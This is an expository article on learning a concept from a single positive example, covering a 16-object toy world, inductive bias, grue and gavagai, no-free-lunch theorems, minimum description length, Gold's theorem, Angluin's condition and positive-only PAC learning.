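# Learning a concept from a single positive example

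## What it means to learn a rule from one positive example

Learning a concept from a single positive example means working out what belongs to a category after seeing only one of its members. For example, a child sees a parent point at an animal and say "dog", or a doctor has one scan showing an unusual brain lesion and wants to find every other scan that shows it. The learner gets one instance, perhaps with a name, and must decide whether each new object belongs to the category. Psychologists study the problem because people learn the meanings of words largely from positive examples. Computer scientists study it because most machine learning methods need many labelled examples, usually including non-members. In *CLEAR*, Kozerawski and Turk (2018) still described learning from one image, with no counterexamples, as a novel problem for image recognition.

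In a game described in *Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2006), one player thinks of a simple arithmetical rule over the numbers from 1 to 100 and reveals that 16 fits it. The other player must decide which of the remaining 99 numbers also fit. There is little reason to think 99 does, but 17 is close to 16, 6 shares a digit with it, and 32 is also even and a power of two. Each of these resemblances suggests a different rule, which makes the decision difficult.

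### The terms, and a world of 16 objects

A smaller world lets us check every answer by hand. It has 16 objects, one for each combination of four attributes: shape (round or square), colour (red or blue), texture (smooth or rough) and size (small or large). These objects are the *domain*, meaning everything the learner may have to judge. Someone picks up the round, red, smooth, small object and says, "This is a dax."

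A *concept* is a rule that sorts every object in the domain into members and non-members, and its *extension* is the set of objects it includes. If "dax" means "round and red", the extension has four objects, because texture and size can vary. The rule "neither square nor blue" has the same extension. No yes-or-no question about the 16 objects could distinguish the two rules, so they count as one concept here.

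A *positive example* is an object labelled as a member of the concept, and a *negative example* is one labelled as a non-member. The learner here has one positive example and no negative ones. It also has a *hypothesis space*, the set of concepts it can consider. In *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026), which uses pictures of animals, a concept is any non-empty set of attributes, and a picture is a member if it has all of them. The paper opens with a white horse that has a horn, wings and a crescent symbol, where the new word might refer to the colour, the shape, the symbol or some combination. Similarly, if the example of a dax is round, red, small and smooth, a dax could be anything round, anything red and small, or anything smooth. Fifteen such rules fit the example, and 32,768 do if any grouping of objects can be a concept.

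The teaching notes *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* define the domain as a set X and the target concept as a function c that gives each object in X the value 1 or 0. The learner looks for a hypothesis h with h(x) = c(x) for every x in X. Generalizing from seen to unseen objects is normally justified by an assumption, also stated in the notes, that a hypothesis that fits the target well over a *sufficiently large* set of training examples will also fit it well on other objects. One example is not a sufficiently large set on any reading, so something else must justify the learner's answers here.

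A *classifier* is any procedure that takes the description of an object and returns a label. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a classifier that takes the colour and softness of a papaya and returns tasty or not tasty. Many classifiers first compute a score and return yes when it passes a threshold. Either way, a classifier has an *extension*, the set of all objects for which it would return yes, even if no one ever looked at that set or meant to choose it.

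Three more terms concern how well a learner does, and they are easy to run together.

- *Loss* is a number that measures how far a classifier's outputs are from the labels it was given. Training usually means adjusting the classifier until the loss is small.
- *Classification error* is the share of objects in the domain that the classifier puts on the wrong side.
- *Reward* is a number that a learner receives after it acts. It scores the outcome without naming the action that would have been right.

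The learner can compute its loss from the one label it has, but not its classification error, which also depends on the 15 labels it lacks. Suppose "dax" means "round and red" and the loss counts mistakes on labelled objects. The rule "everything is a dax" then has a loss of zero but is wrong about 12 of the 16 objects.

### Four tasks called one-shot learning

The phrase "one-shot learning" covers at least four tasks, and a good result on one of them is often weak evidence about the others.

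Machine-learning research on learning from one example mostly studies *N-way one-shot classification*, in which the learner gets one labelled example of each of N classes and must assign every new object to one of them. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) uses a slightly more general task in its experiments, with k labelled examples of each of N classes that the system had not met in training. In the one-shot form, k is one. Random guessing is right one time in N, or 20% of the time with five classes.

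Adding a second labelled object to the toy world shows why this is the easier task. Someone calls the square, blue, rough, small object a "wug". In this example, "dax" means "round and red", "wug" means "square and blue", and every test object is one or the other. The learner counts the attributes that a new object shares with each example and picks the label of the closer one. Both examples are small, so size never matters, and they differ in the other three attributes, so there are no ties. Every dax matches the dax example in shape and colour, which is two of those three attributes, and every wug matches the wug example in the same two. The learner therefore gets all six remaining objects right, three daxes and three wugs.

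The same learner, comparing objects in the same way, does worse on the original question of which of the 16 objects are daxes. It accepts the eight that are closer to the dax example than to the wug. Four of these are round and red, so they are daxes. The other four, the round, blue, smooth pair and the square, red, smooth pair, are not. So a learner with a perfect score on the two-way test is wrong about half of the objects it accepts. If "dax" had meant "round, red and smooth", the nearest-example method would still have made no mistakes between daxes and wugs, so the two-way test can't show which of the two meanings is correct.

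The wug helped the learner by serving as a negative example, which marked roughly where daxes end in one direction. Without it, the dax is the only labelled example and therefore the nearest one to every object, so a learner that picks the nearest example will call everything a dax. The guesser's success rate of one in N likewise becomes 100% when N is one, because there is only one class to choose.

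*One-class one-shot learning* means deciding membership in one category from one positive example, with no example of any other category. *Few-Shot One-Class Classification via Meta-Learning* (2020) distinguishes this task from the earlier N-way methods it discusses, which all require examples from each class. Kruspe (2019), in *One-Way Prototypical Networks*, explains that an N-way system turns its distances into probabilities by comparing them with one another, which is impossible with a single class. A distance of, say, 3.7 has no meaning by itself, because distances have no upper limit and no natural cut-off. Categories also differ in width. In Kruspe's example, a distance that is far too large for "Bobtail cat" may be quite ordinary between two members of "insect". A learner with one example has no direct way to tell how wide its category is.

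Adults do a version of this task in word-learning experiments. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) reanalyses 12 online experiments by Lewis and Frank. In some trials, participants saw a new word with one picture, such as a Dalmatian, and then picked out of 24 pictures everything else the word could name. Each trial amounts to 24 yes-or-no decisions, which the participant makes without being told whether the word covers only Dalmatians, all dogs or all animals.

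*Meta-Meta Classification for One-Shot Learning* (2020) gives two practical uses: searching a database of scans for a type of brain lesion, and searching the pictures from an automatic wildlife camera for one species. It also notes that almost all earlier work used the N-way form, usually with five classes, and calls the "one against everything else" form under-studied or perhaps never studied. "Never" seems too strong, since Kozerawski and Turk had posed a stricter version two years before, but earlier work did heavily favor the N-way form.

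*Hyperbolic Dual Feature Augmentation for Open-Environment* (2025) defines few-shot open-set recognition as assigning objects to N known classes while also detecting objects that belong to none of them. The learner must decide where a category ends, as it must when learning from a single positive example, but it still has other classes to compare with. Those comparisons are not enough, because an object can be nearest to a class without belonging to it. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) found that classifiers built for a fixed list of classes accept outsiders with high confidence when the outsiders lie close to a known class, and that a stronger image encoder can make this worse.

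*Recognising the same individual again* also starts from one labelled picture, but the learner has to identify a particular object rather than a kind of object. A dax painted blue is still the same object, while a perfect copy of it is a different one. *WALDO* (2026), a system that looks for one particular object in cluttered scenes, relies on this distinction between category and instance. It reports whether the object is present as a separate output, instead of assuming that it is somewhere in the picture. Face recognition is the familiar case. *Learning from a Single Labeled Face and a Stream of Unlabeled Data* (Kveton and Valko, 2026) considers a computer that has one labelled image of its owner and none of anybody else. The paper works with raw pixels, as an earlier generation of face recognition did. The learner knows from the start that the label applies to only one person, so it doesn't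 have to work out whether a label means "Dalmatian" or "dog". It still has to decide how much difference to tolerate, because it doesn't know how much one person's face can change with expression, age or a new moustache.

The fourth task is *imitating one demonstration*. Somebody lifts the dax into a tray once, and a robot must do the same when the objects are in other places. The robot outputs a series of movements, and people judge it by the result. The task involves a concept problem, since "the same" could mean moving this object, any red object, or whichever object is nearest the tray. But the result doesn't reliably show whether the robot has learned the concept. The robot may have the right concept and drop the object, or it may put a dax in the tray every time without classifying the other 15 objects, because the task requires only one dax in the tray.

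### Rules that accept too much and rules that accept too little

A wrong rule can accept non-members or reject members. Chen and colleagues' classifiers accepted too much. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) reports the opposite failure in an experiment with the number game. Given a single number such as 15, 10 or 43, people accepted some nearby numbers and numbers that shared a rule with it, such as multiples of five. OpenAI's o1-mini, a now outdated language model, hardly went beyond the number it had been shown. Such an answer accepts no non-members, but a learner that recognises only the example has learned nothing it can use on a new object.

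The table compares several rules in the toy world, again on the assumption that "dax" means "round and red". Of the 15 objects other than the example, three are daxes and 12 are not. *Accuracy* is the share of the 15 that the rule gets right. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of daxes that the rule accepts and the share of non-daxes that it rejects.

| Rule for "dax" | Daxes accepted (of 3) | Non-daxes accepted (of 12) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
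|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the example itself | 0 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Round, red and smooth | 1 | 0 | 87% | 67% |
| Round and red (correct) | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Round and smooth | 1 | 2 | 73% | 58% |
| Round | 3 | 4 | 73% | 83% |
| Everything | 3 | 12 | 20% | 50% |

"Round and smooth" includes some objects that are not daxes and excludes some that are, which tends to happen when a learner picks the wrong attribute and not merely the wrong number of attributes. "Only the example itself" has higher accuracy than "round", at 80% against 73%, although it includes no other daxes and "round" includes all of them. Its accuracy is high because most objects are not daxes and it excludes every new object.

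This gets worse as members become rarer. In the word-learning experiments, 16 of the 24 pictures came from outside the taught domain, so a participant who picked nothing would be right about at least two thirds of the pictures. The synthetic test by Ogata and colleagues has two members and six non-members to classify, so a system that always answered no would be 75% accurate. They report balanced accuracy instead, which gives such a system 50%, the same as a coin flip.

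Balanced accuracy can also be misleading when members are rare. Suppose a wildlife camera takes 10,000 pictures, 20 of which show the wanted species, and a rule is right about 95% of the members and 95% of the non-members. The rule finds 19 of the 20 but also accepts 499 other pictures, so fewer than one in 25 of the pictures it accepts shows the right animal. Whether that is acceptable depends on the application. A biologist can look through 518 pictures in an afternoon, but a computer that unlocked for one stranger in 20 would not be secure.

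The two failures usually trade off against each other. In the simplest method that Kveton and Valko describe, the computer accepts a new face if its distance from the labelled face is at most some radius R. As R grows, the share of the owner's pictures that the computer accepts never falls, and neither does the share of strangers. Kveton and Valko advise using the smallest radius that accepts a high share of the owner's pictures and a tolerably low share of strangers. This is sensible for someone who can measure both shares, as they could with videos of 43 people whose identities they knew. The owner's computer can't work out either share because it has only one labelled face, which every radius accepts.

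## Why one example cannot select a rule without prior assumptions

The owner's one labelled face gives the computer no basis for choosing one radius over another. The toy world has the same problem, but it is small enough that we can count the possible rules.

1. Each of the 16 objects can be in or out of a concept, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 concepts.
2. The one labelled dax eliminates every concept that leaves it out, which is half of them, and 32,768 remain.
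3. Take any other object, such as the square, blue, rough, large one. Pair each remaining concept with the concept that differs from it only on this object. Both fit the example, and exactly one of them includes the object. So 16,384 of the remaining concepts include it and 16,384 don't.
4. A learner with no reason to prefer some of the remaining concepts to others therefore has no reason to answer yes rather than no, about this object or any of the other 14.

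The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued for this conclusion in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the examples. One way to find a learner's bias is to ask which assumption, added to the example, would make its answer follow logically. If the learner calls the large version of the dax a dax too, the assumption could be that size never matters. The learner's answer doesn't follow from the example alone, which fits equally well with size mattering.

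More labels don't remove the need for a bias. Each new label halves the set of remaining concepts, but the remaining concepts still split evenly on whether each unlabeled object belongs. With 16 objects, 15 labels leave two concepts, which disagree about the last object. In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, Yudkowsky calculates that for objects with 40 two-valued attributes, a learner that considered every possible concept would need a labeled example of every possible object, over a trillion in total.

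### Version spaces and the similarity gradient

Mitchell used the term *version space* for the set of hypotheses that agree with every label so far. A learner can represent this set by tracking only the most specific and most general hypotheses that still fit. After one dax, the most specific is "only this object" and the most general is "everything". A cautious learner might answer only when every hypothesis in the version space gives the same label. But these two hypotheses disagree about all 15 other objects, so this learner would not classify any of them.

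Now suppose the learner considers only *conjunctions*, rules such as "red and round" that list the values an object must have. For each attribute, a rule can require one value, require the other, or ignore the attribute, which makes 3^4 = 81 rules. A rule that fits the dax can require only values that the dax has, so for each attribute it either requires that value or ignores it. That leaves 2^4 = 16 rules. (The earlier count of 15 left out the rule that requires nothing and so accepts everything.)

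A rule includes an object that differs from the dax in k attributes only if the rule ignores all k of them. The rule can use or ignore each of the other 4 − k attributes, so 2^(4−k) of the 16 rules include the object, a fraction of 2^−k.

| Attributes in which the object differs from the dax | Number of such objects | Conjunctions that include it (of 16) | Share of conjunctions | Share of all 32,768 concepts |
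|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 6.25% | 50% |

This gradient looks like a judgement of similarity, although the learner was given no measure of similarity. Murphy describes the same method of giving every consistent hypothesis equal weight, and notes that it behaves much like methods that count shared features. The gradient comes from restricting the hypotheses to conjunctions. The last column, which uses the same example and counting method without that restriction, is flat.

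The restriction also eliminated 65,455 concepts before the learner saw an example, while seeing the dax eliminated only 65 more. Yudkowsky makes the same comparison for a world with 24 kinds of day, where a learner limited to conjunctions considers 109 concepts instead of 16,777,216. He concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias".

Even so, the restriction doesn't settle which objects to accept. No unseen object satisfies more than half of the 16 rules, so a learner that follows the majority accepts nothing new and is undecided about the four nearest objects. The restriction may also exclude the correct rule. If "dax" means "round or red", no conjunction is correct, however many examples the learner sees. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, called this a fundamental difficulty for any learner with a fixed language, because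 it can't learn a concept that it can't describe. They proposed a way to extend the learner's language automatically.

### Grue and gavagai

The gradient also depends on which attributes the rules can use. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why this matters in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a new word, "grue", for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so today's evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the first rule predicts that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, and the second predicts that they will be blue.

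Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial, with a date in its definition, only because we start with the words "green" and "blue". People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise) would find "green" artificial, because they would have to define it as "grue if examined before the date, bleen otherwise".

The same construction works in the toy world, with texture in place of the date. An object is "rue" if it is red and smooth or blue and rough, and "bled" if it is blue and smooth or red and rough. A learner that uses rue and bled instead of red and blue still has four two-valued attributes and can still describe all 16 objects. It describes the dax as "round, rue, smooth and small", and 16 conjunctions in its vocabulary fit the dax.

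| New object | Share of rules that include it, with red and blue | Share of rules that include it, with rue and bled |
|---|---|---|
| Round, red, rough, small | 50% | 25% |
| Round, blue, rough, small | 25% | 50% |

For a learner that uses red and blue, the red object differs from the dax only in texture, but for one that uses rue and bled it differs in two attributes, because a rough red thing is bled. The reverse is true of the blue object. Both learners had the same example and counted differences in the same way, so only their vocabulary can explain why they rank the objects differently.

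In W. V. Quine's puzzle from *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist is studying a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts and stages of one. Observations after the date can distinguish green from grue, but seeing more rabbits won't settle what "gavagai" means, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first have to translate "same", which raises a similar doubt.

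Quine concluded that there may be no fact about which translation is right. The problem of learning from one example doesn't depend on that conclusion. The toy world excluded his alternatives from the start. Its domain consists of 16 whole objects, so "dax" can't mean a corner of an object or a moment in its history. The count of 65,536 concepts therefore already depends on an assumption about what kind of thing a word can name.

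### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems extend the counting argument to any finite domain. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a short version. Suppose there are n objects and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m objects. Then k^(n−m) ways of labelling the whole domain fit those labels. For any unseen object, each of the k labels appears in exactly k^(n−m−1) of these labellings. With n = 16, k = 2 and m = 1, the two counts are 32,768 and 16,384, as in the toy world.

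David Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) shows that, loosely speaking, for any two learning methods A and B, A has the lower expected error on unseen objects for as many targets as B does. This is true even if A is cross-validation, which picks whichever procedure does best on data held back from training, and B picks whichever does worst. In the toy world, the rules "only the example", "round and red" and "everything" each get 7.5 of the 15 unseen objects right on average over the 32,768 concepts, the same as flipping a coin.

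That average gives every concept equal weight, and the theorem depends on this. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states the assumption that the target comes from a *uniform distribution*, in which all functions are equally likely. For yes-or-no labels, this is like deciding what is a dax by flipping a fair coin for each object. One object's label would then be no evidence about another's, however similar the two objects were. Words aren't assigned this way, and *7.6 Limitations*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, reasonably concludes that learning is possible because some functions are more likely than others.

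So the theorem shows that success depends on how well the learner's bias matches the concepts it meets, not that learning from one example must fail. A uniform distribution isn't a neutral starting point, because it is a strong assumption that the labels are unrelated. If the 16 conjunctions are equally likely instead, "only the example" gets about 10.9 of the 15 objects right on average, and "everything" gets about 4.1.

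Experience can be a good source of a learner's bias in practice, but it can't be the only one. Goodman's own solution relied on experience: he preferred "green" to "grue" because people have used "green" in many past predictions. Networks trained on many related tasks also acquire a bias from those tasks. But Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to learning from past concepts. However many complete concepts a learner has seen, every possible next concept is still consistent with them, and expecting the next one to resemble the others is itself a bias.

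### Does simplicity settle the matter?

Most of the 32,768 concepts are arbitrary lists of objects, which a learner could avoid by choosing the simplest rule that fits. In a language of conjunctions, the simplest rule that fits the dax is "everything", because it mentions no attributes. It is also the simplest rule for any other single positive example, and further positive examples can't refute it. If we forbid it, "round", "red", "smooth" and "small" tie for simplest, and each accepts a different set of eight objects.

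A learner could favor simpler rules without always choosing the simplest. Suppose it multiplies a rule's weight by a factor w for each attribute in the rule. An object that differs from the dax in k attributes then has a probability of (1/(1+w))^k of being a dax. With w = 1, every rule has equal weight and the probability is 2^−k again. With w = 1/2, the four objects that differ in one attribute get 67%, and those that differ in more get less than 50%. With w = 1/4, the probabilities for k = 1 to 4 are 80%, 64%, 51% and 41%, so a learner that accepts anything above 50% accepts every object except the exact opposite of the dax. The result depends heavily on w, and a single dax gives the learner little basis for choosing it.

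Simplicity also depends on the language. "Red" is one word in the original vocabulary, but with rue and bled it becomes "rue and smooth, or bled and rough". *7.6 Limitations* works through a case with three yes-or-no features and a second set of three built by combining them. Switching to the second set reduces one rule from a large decision tree to a single feature, but turns another from a single feature into a complicated rule. Ebtekar and colleagues argue more generally that any set of prior probabilities can count as a preference for simplicity, because one can always invent a code that gives the likelier hypotheses shorter descriptions.

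Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that statistical learning theory gives no independent reason to prefer simple rules, because its theorems connect good generalization to a simple *class* of rules. A simple class is roughly one too inflexible to fit every possible set of labels, and the individual rules in it can be as complicated as you like. By that standard, 81 concepts picked at random would do as well as the 81 conjunctions. The theorems limit how far a rule's error on a large enough sample can differ from its error on new objects, but they give no reason to think that any rule in the class is a good one.

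The best defence of simplicity in *7.6 Limitations* is that languages evolved to be useful, so simplicity isn't suspect just because it depends on language. This is plausible for "red" and "round". If it is right, the vocabulary contains information about which groupings tend to matter, and the learner had that information before it saw the dax.

### The reply from minimum description length

The most precise version of the appeal to simplicity is the *minimum description length* principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), the best explanation of some data is the shortest description of that data. In a *two-part code*, the description is a rule followed by whatever else is needed to recover the data given that rule. A rule that accepts everything is short, but it does little to narrow down which object the learner saw.

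*Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* gives the code length for d objects from a set of m as the length of the set's description plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose d objects from m. With one example, the second part is log₂ m. Singling out the dax takes four bits among all 16 objects, three among the round ones, two among those that are both round and red, and none if the rule includes only the dax. The rule "everything" is therefore no longer chosen automatically.

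But this doesn't select a rule either. Suppose the code uses one bit per attribute to say whether the rule mentions it, and another bit to give the value of each attribute mentioned. A rule that mentions j attributes then takes 4 + j bits. It accepts 2^(4−j) objects, so identifying the dax among them takes another 4 − j bits. The total is 8 bits for each of the 16 rules.

A small change to the code breaks the tie. If "round", "square" and "either" take the same number of bits, and the same holds for the other attributes, all the rules are equally long and "only the example" wins. If "either" is short enough, "everything" wins. "Everything" also wins if the code has to reproduce only the label, not the object, because it then needs no bits to pick out the example from among the daxes. Counting those bits makes sense if somebody drew the example from among the daxes, which is an assumption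 about how the learner came to see it.

The choice of code matters less with more data. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) discusses this for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data on a chosen universal computer. For any two fixed computers, the difference in complexity per symbol approaches zero as the data grow. But for any particular piece of data, we can choose two computers that give complexities as far apart as we like. A single dax takes four bits to describe, so even a small difference between computers could decide which rule is shortest.

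Learners that choose the shortest consistent rule also have a guarantee, but it needs many examples. According to *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), if the correct rule takes k bits to describe, on the order of k/ε samples are enough to bring the error rate down to ε. For an eight-bit rule and a 10% error rate, that is 80 labelled objects, up to a constant factor. These must also be independent draws from the same source as the test objects, so they would normally include non-members.

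Ebtekar and colleagues defend a preference for short programs while accepting that it comes from outside the data. They measure a program's length relative to everything the learner already has, including its language, memory and tools. An English speaker has a short word for "red" but needs a whole sentence to describe "rue". They prove that another predictor can do much better than their ideal learner only if its code already contains extra information about the data. No computer can run that ideal learner exactly, but the proposal explains why "red" was a more natural guess than "rue" even before anyone picked up the dax.

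## Why the absence of negative examples is a separate obstacle

A learner with the right vocabulary and a sensible preference for short rules still has the difficulty that it never sees a non-member. Suppose the learner considers only conjunctions, "dax" means "round and red", and someone shows it a second dax that is round, red, rough and large. This rules out every conjunction that requires a texture or a size. Of the 16 conjunctions that fit the first dax, four remain: "round and red", "round", "red" and "everything". The other two kinds of dax fit all four, so seeing them, however often, would eliminate none.

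Two non-members would settle the question. A round, blue non-member refutes "round" and "everything", and a square, red one refutes "red". A rule that is too narrow can be refuted by a member that it excludes, but a rule that is too broad includes every member, so only a non-member can refute it. If any grouping of objects can be a concept, then even after the learner has seen all four daxes, there are 4,096 ways to label the other 12 objects, and each gives a concept that still fits.

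### Choosing the narrowest rule that fits

Since positive examples can correct only rules that are too narrow, a learner could start with the most specific hypothesis and generalize it whenever a positive example doesn't fit. Riddle (1999) describes this method, called *Find-S*. After the first dax, the learner's rule is "round, red, smooth and small". After the second, it is "round and red", and it doesn't change after that. If each example is a random dax, the rule covers 25% of the daxes after one example, 56% on average after two, and 94% after five.

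Find-S ignores negative examples. Riddle explains that a negative example could never force it to change its rule, provided that the hypothesis space contains the correct concept and the labels contain no mistakes. She calls these conditions a "Big If", and the rule can become too general when either one fails. If someone wrongly calls a round, blue object a dax, the rule loses its colour requirement and becomes "round", and no later dax can restore that requirement. If "dax" means "round or red", a round, blue dax and a square, red one make the learner drop both shape and colour, and it soon accepts everything.

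### Gold's theorem

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold asked which languages a learner could work out from example sentences alone. He treated a language as a set of sentences, so it is a concept in the sense used here. The learner sees sentences from the language one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence eventually appears. After each one, the learner names a language. It *identifies the language in the limit* if, from some point on, it always names the right one. It doesn't have to know when it has reached that point.

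Gold proved that no learner can identify every language from positive examples alone in a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. Let the sentences be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let the infinite language contain all of them. Suppose some learner could identify every language in the class.

1. The presenter shows the number 1 over and over. This is a complete presentation of the language {1}, so the learner must eventually name {1}.
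2. The presenter then switches to 2 and repeats it. The sequence so far could be a presentation of {1, 2}, so the learner must eventually name {1, 2}.
3. The presenter continues with 3, then 4, and so on, switching each time the learner names the finite set it has seen.
4. The whole sequence contains every number, so the right answer is the infinite language. But the learner has named a finite language infinitely many times, so it never settles on the right answer.

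Without the infinite language, the class is easy to learn because the learner can name exactly the set of numbers it has seen. The full class is also easy to learn if the presenter includes labelled non-members. The learner names the infinite language until a non-member appears, then names the set of members seen so far. So the impossibility comes from the lack of non-members, since the learner already has unlimited time and sees every member.

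In the toy world, a learner that assumes the only daxes are those it has seen will be right once it has seen them all. This counts as identification in Gold's sense, but the learner then has no unseen daxes left to predict.

Some people use Gold's theorem to argue that children have an innate ability specific to language. As Johnson (2004) describes the argument, children who get no negative information need something else to keep them from settling on a language that allows too much, and this is most plausibly such an ability. He adds that views differ about what the theorem shows. It shows that some restriction is necessary under Gold's conditions, but not that the restriction is innate or specific to language. Those conditions are also very strict, because the learner has to recover the language exactly for every possible order of presentation.

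### Angluin's condition

In 1980, Dana Angluin identified a condition that a class of languages must meet to be learnable from positive examples despite Gold's result. Each language L in the class must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its members such that no other language in the class both contains the tell-tale and is a subset of L. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can name L without the risk that the correct language is a proper subset of L.

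*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) gives an example where this fails, a class containing the set of all integers and every set that leaves out exactly one. Any finite set of integers omits some integer i, so "all integers except i" contains it too, and the full set has no tell-tale. The paper studies learners that may keep a list of guesses. Here, two guesses are enough for one of them to eventually be right and stay right. The first is "all integers", and the second is "all integers except the one closest to zero that has not appeared yet", with a fixed rule for ties.

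According to *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026), even the regular languages, a basic class in computer science, fail Angluin's condition. The paper also notes that the learner needs a way to find tell-tales, so their existence isn't enough. This matters when the learner must be a computer program, as Gold required. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) drops Gold's requirement, and the existence of tell-tales is then sufficient for a countable class.

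The conjunctions in the toy world all have tell-tales. For "round and red", two daxes that differ in texture and size are enough. A single dax is a tell-tale only for "round, red, smooth and small", because any wider conjunction that includes it also contains this narrower one. One example could be a tell-tale for a more useful concept if the class had no narrower concepts. If the learner knows that every word names either round and red, round and blue, square and red, or square and blue things, one dax identifies the concept, but only because the learner already knew how wide the categories were.

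### What counts as success in positive-only learning

Gold's learner has unlimited time and must end up exactly right. Leslie Valiant's 1984 work inspired *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, in which the learner gets a limited sample and may make some errors. The positive-only version of PAC learning has four parts.

- An unknown distribution D determines how often each object turns up.
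- An unknown concept from a known class determines which objects are members.
- The learner sees n independent draws from D, restricted to members.
- Its error is the probability that a fresh draw from the *whole* of D falls on the wrong side of its rule.

A class of concepts is learnable if, for every error limit ε and every permitted chance of failure δ, there is a number of examples n that is enough to keep the error within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution and every concept in the class. Here the examples are all members of the concept, but accepting a non-member still counts as an error. A rule that accepts everything can therefore have a large error, and a neural network trained only on members can learn this rule.

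Axis-parallel rectangles are learnable in this sense. Suppose a concept accepts objects whose width lies between two limits and whose height lies between two others. On a chart of width against height, the concept is a rectangle. The learner returns the smallest rectangle that contains all its examples, which is the Find-S method applied to measurements instead of two-valued attributes.

1. The learner's rectangle lies inside the true one, so it accepts no non-members. Its only errors are members near the edges.
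2. Along each side of the true rectangle, mark off a strip that contains a share ε/4 of the members. If every strip contains an example, the learner's rectangle misses at most a share ε of the members.
3. All n examples miss a particular strip with probability (1 − ε/4)^n. The probability that they miss at least one of the four strips is therefore at most 4(1 − ε/4)^n, which is less than 4e^(−εn/4).
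4. This is no more than δ if n is at least (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

For an error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 176 examples. With one example, the bound in step 3 is 3.9, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed one. The smallest rectangle around a single point is the point itself, so it accepts no other point.

The figure of 176 examples is enough for any distribution, and typical cases need fewer. If width and height vary continuously and independently among the members, the learner's rectangle after n examples covers, on average, ((n − 1)/(n + 1))² of the members.

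| Positive examples | Average share of members covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 38 | 90% |
| 176 | 98% |

### Why half-planes are harder than rectangles

A *half-plane* is everything on one side of a straight line. No number of positive examples alone is enough to learn half-planes in the PAC sense, even though they look simpler than rectangles.

Suppose 1,000 points lie on a circle, so that a line can separate any one of them from the other 999. One point, chosen at random, is the only non-member. It accounts for half of all draws from D, and the other half is spread evenly over the 999 members. The learner sees 176 random members, so at least 824 points remain unseen, and nothing in its sample shows which of them is the non-member. If it rejects more than a quarter of the unseen points, it wrongly rejects enough members to push its error above 10%. If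 it accepts at least three quarters of them, it accepts the non-member with a probability of at least 75%, and its error is then at least 50%. More examples don't help in general, because the circle could have more points too, such as a million.

The usual measure of a class's complexity, the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, doesn't predict this result. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can shatter. A class *shatters* a set if, for every way of dividing the set into members and non-members, some rule in the class makes exactly that division. The VC dimension is three for half-planes and four for axis-parallel rectangles. When the learner sees both members and non-members, every class with a finite VC dimension is learnable, and the learner can choose any rule in the class that fits a large enough sample.

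Whether a class can be learned from positive examples alone depends on the VC dimension of the *intersections* of its rules. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to a 1989 thesis by Mihaly Gereb-Graus. If the dimension is finite, the learner can return the intersection of all the rules that fit the examples, which contains only objects that must be members. The intersection of overlapping axis-aligned rectangles is another such rectangle, so the dimension stays at four. Intersections of half-planes include polygons with any number of sides. These polygons can shatter any number of points on a circle, so the dimension is infinite.

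Shvaytser (1990), in *A Necessary Condition for Learning from Positive Examples*, gave a test for classes that a learner can't learn from a reasonable (technically, polynomial) number of positive examples. He used it to show that this limit applies to one of the simplest classifiers in machine learning, a neural network with a single threshold unit. The unit outputs yes when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough, which is the same kind of rule as a half-plane, usually with more than two inputs.

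### What Natarajan proved, and what remained open

The intersection of rules from a class may not itself be in the class. A *proper* learner must return a rule from the class, while an *improper* learner may return any rule. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, credit Balas Natarajan with characterizing proper learning from positive examples in 1987, though they note in a footnote that he required zero false positives. He showed that, under this requirement, a class of finite VC dimension is properly learnable exactly when the intersection of all the rules that fit a sample is always in the class. He conjectured that the same condition would apply if the learner could accept a few non-members.

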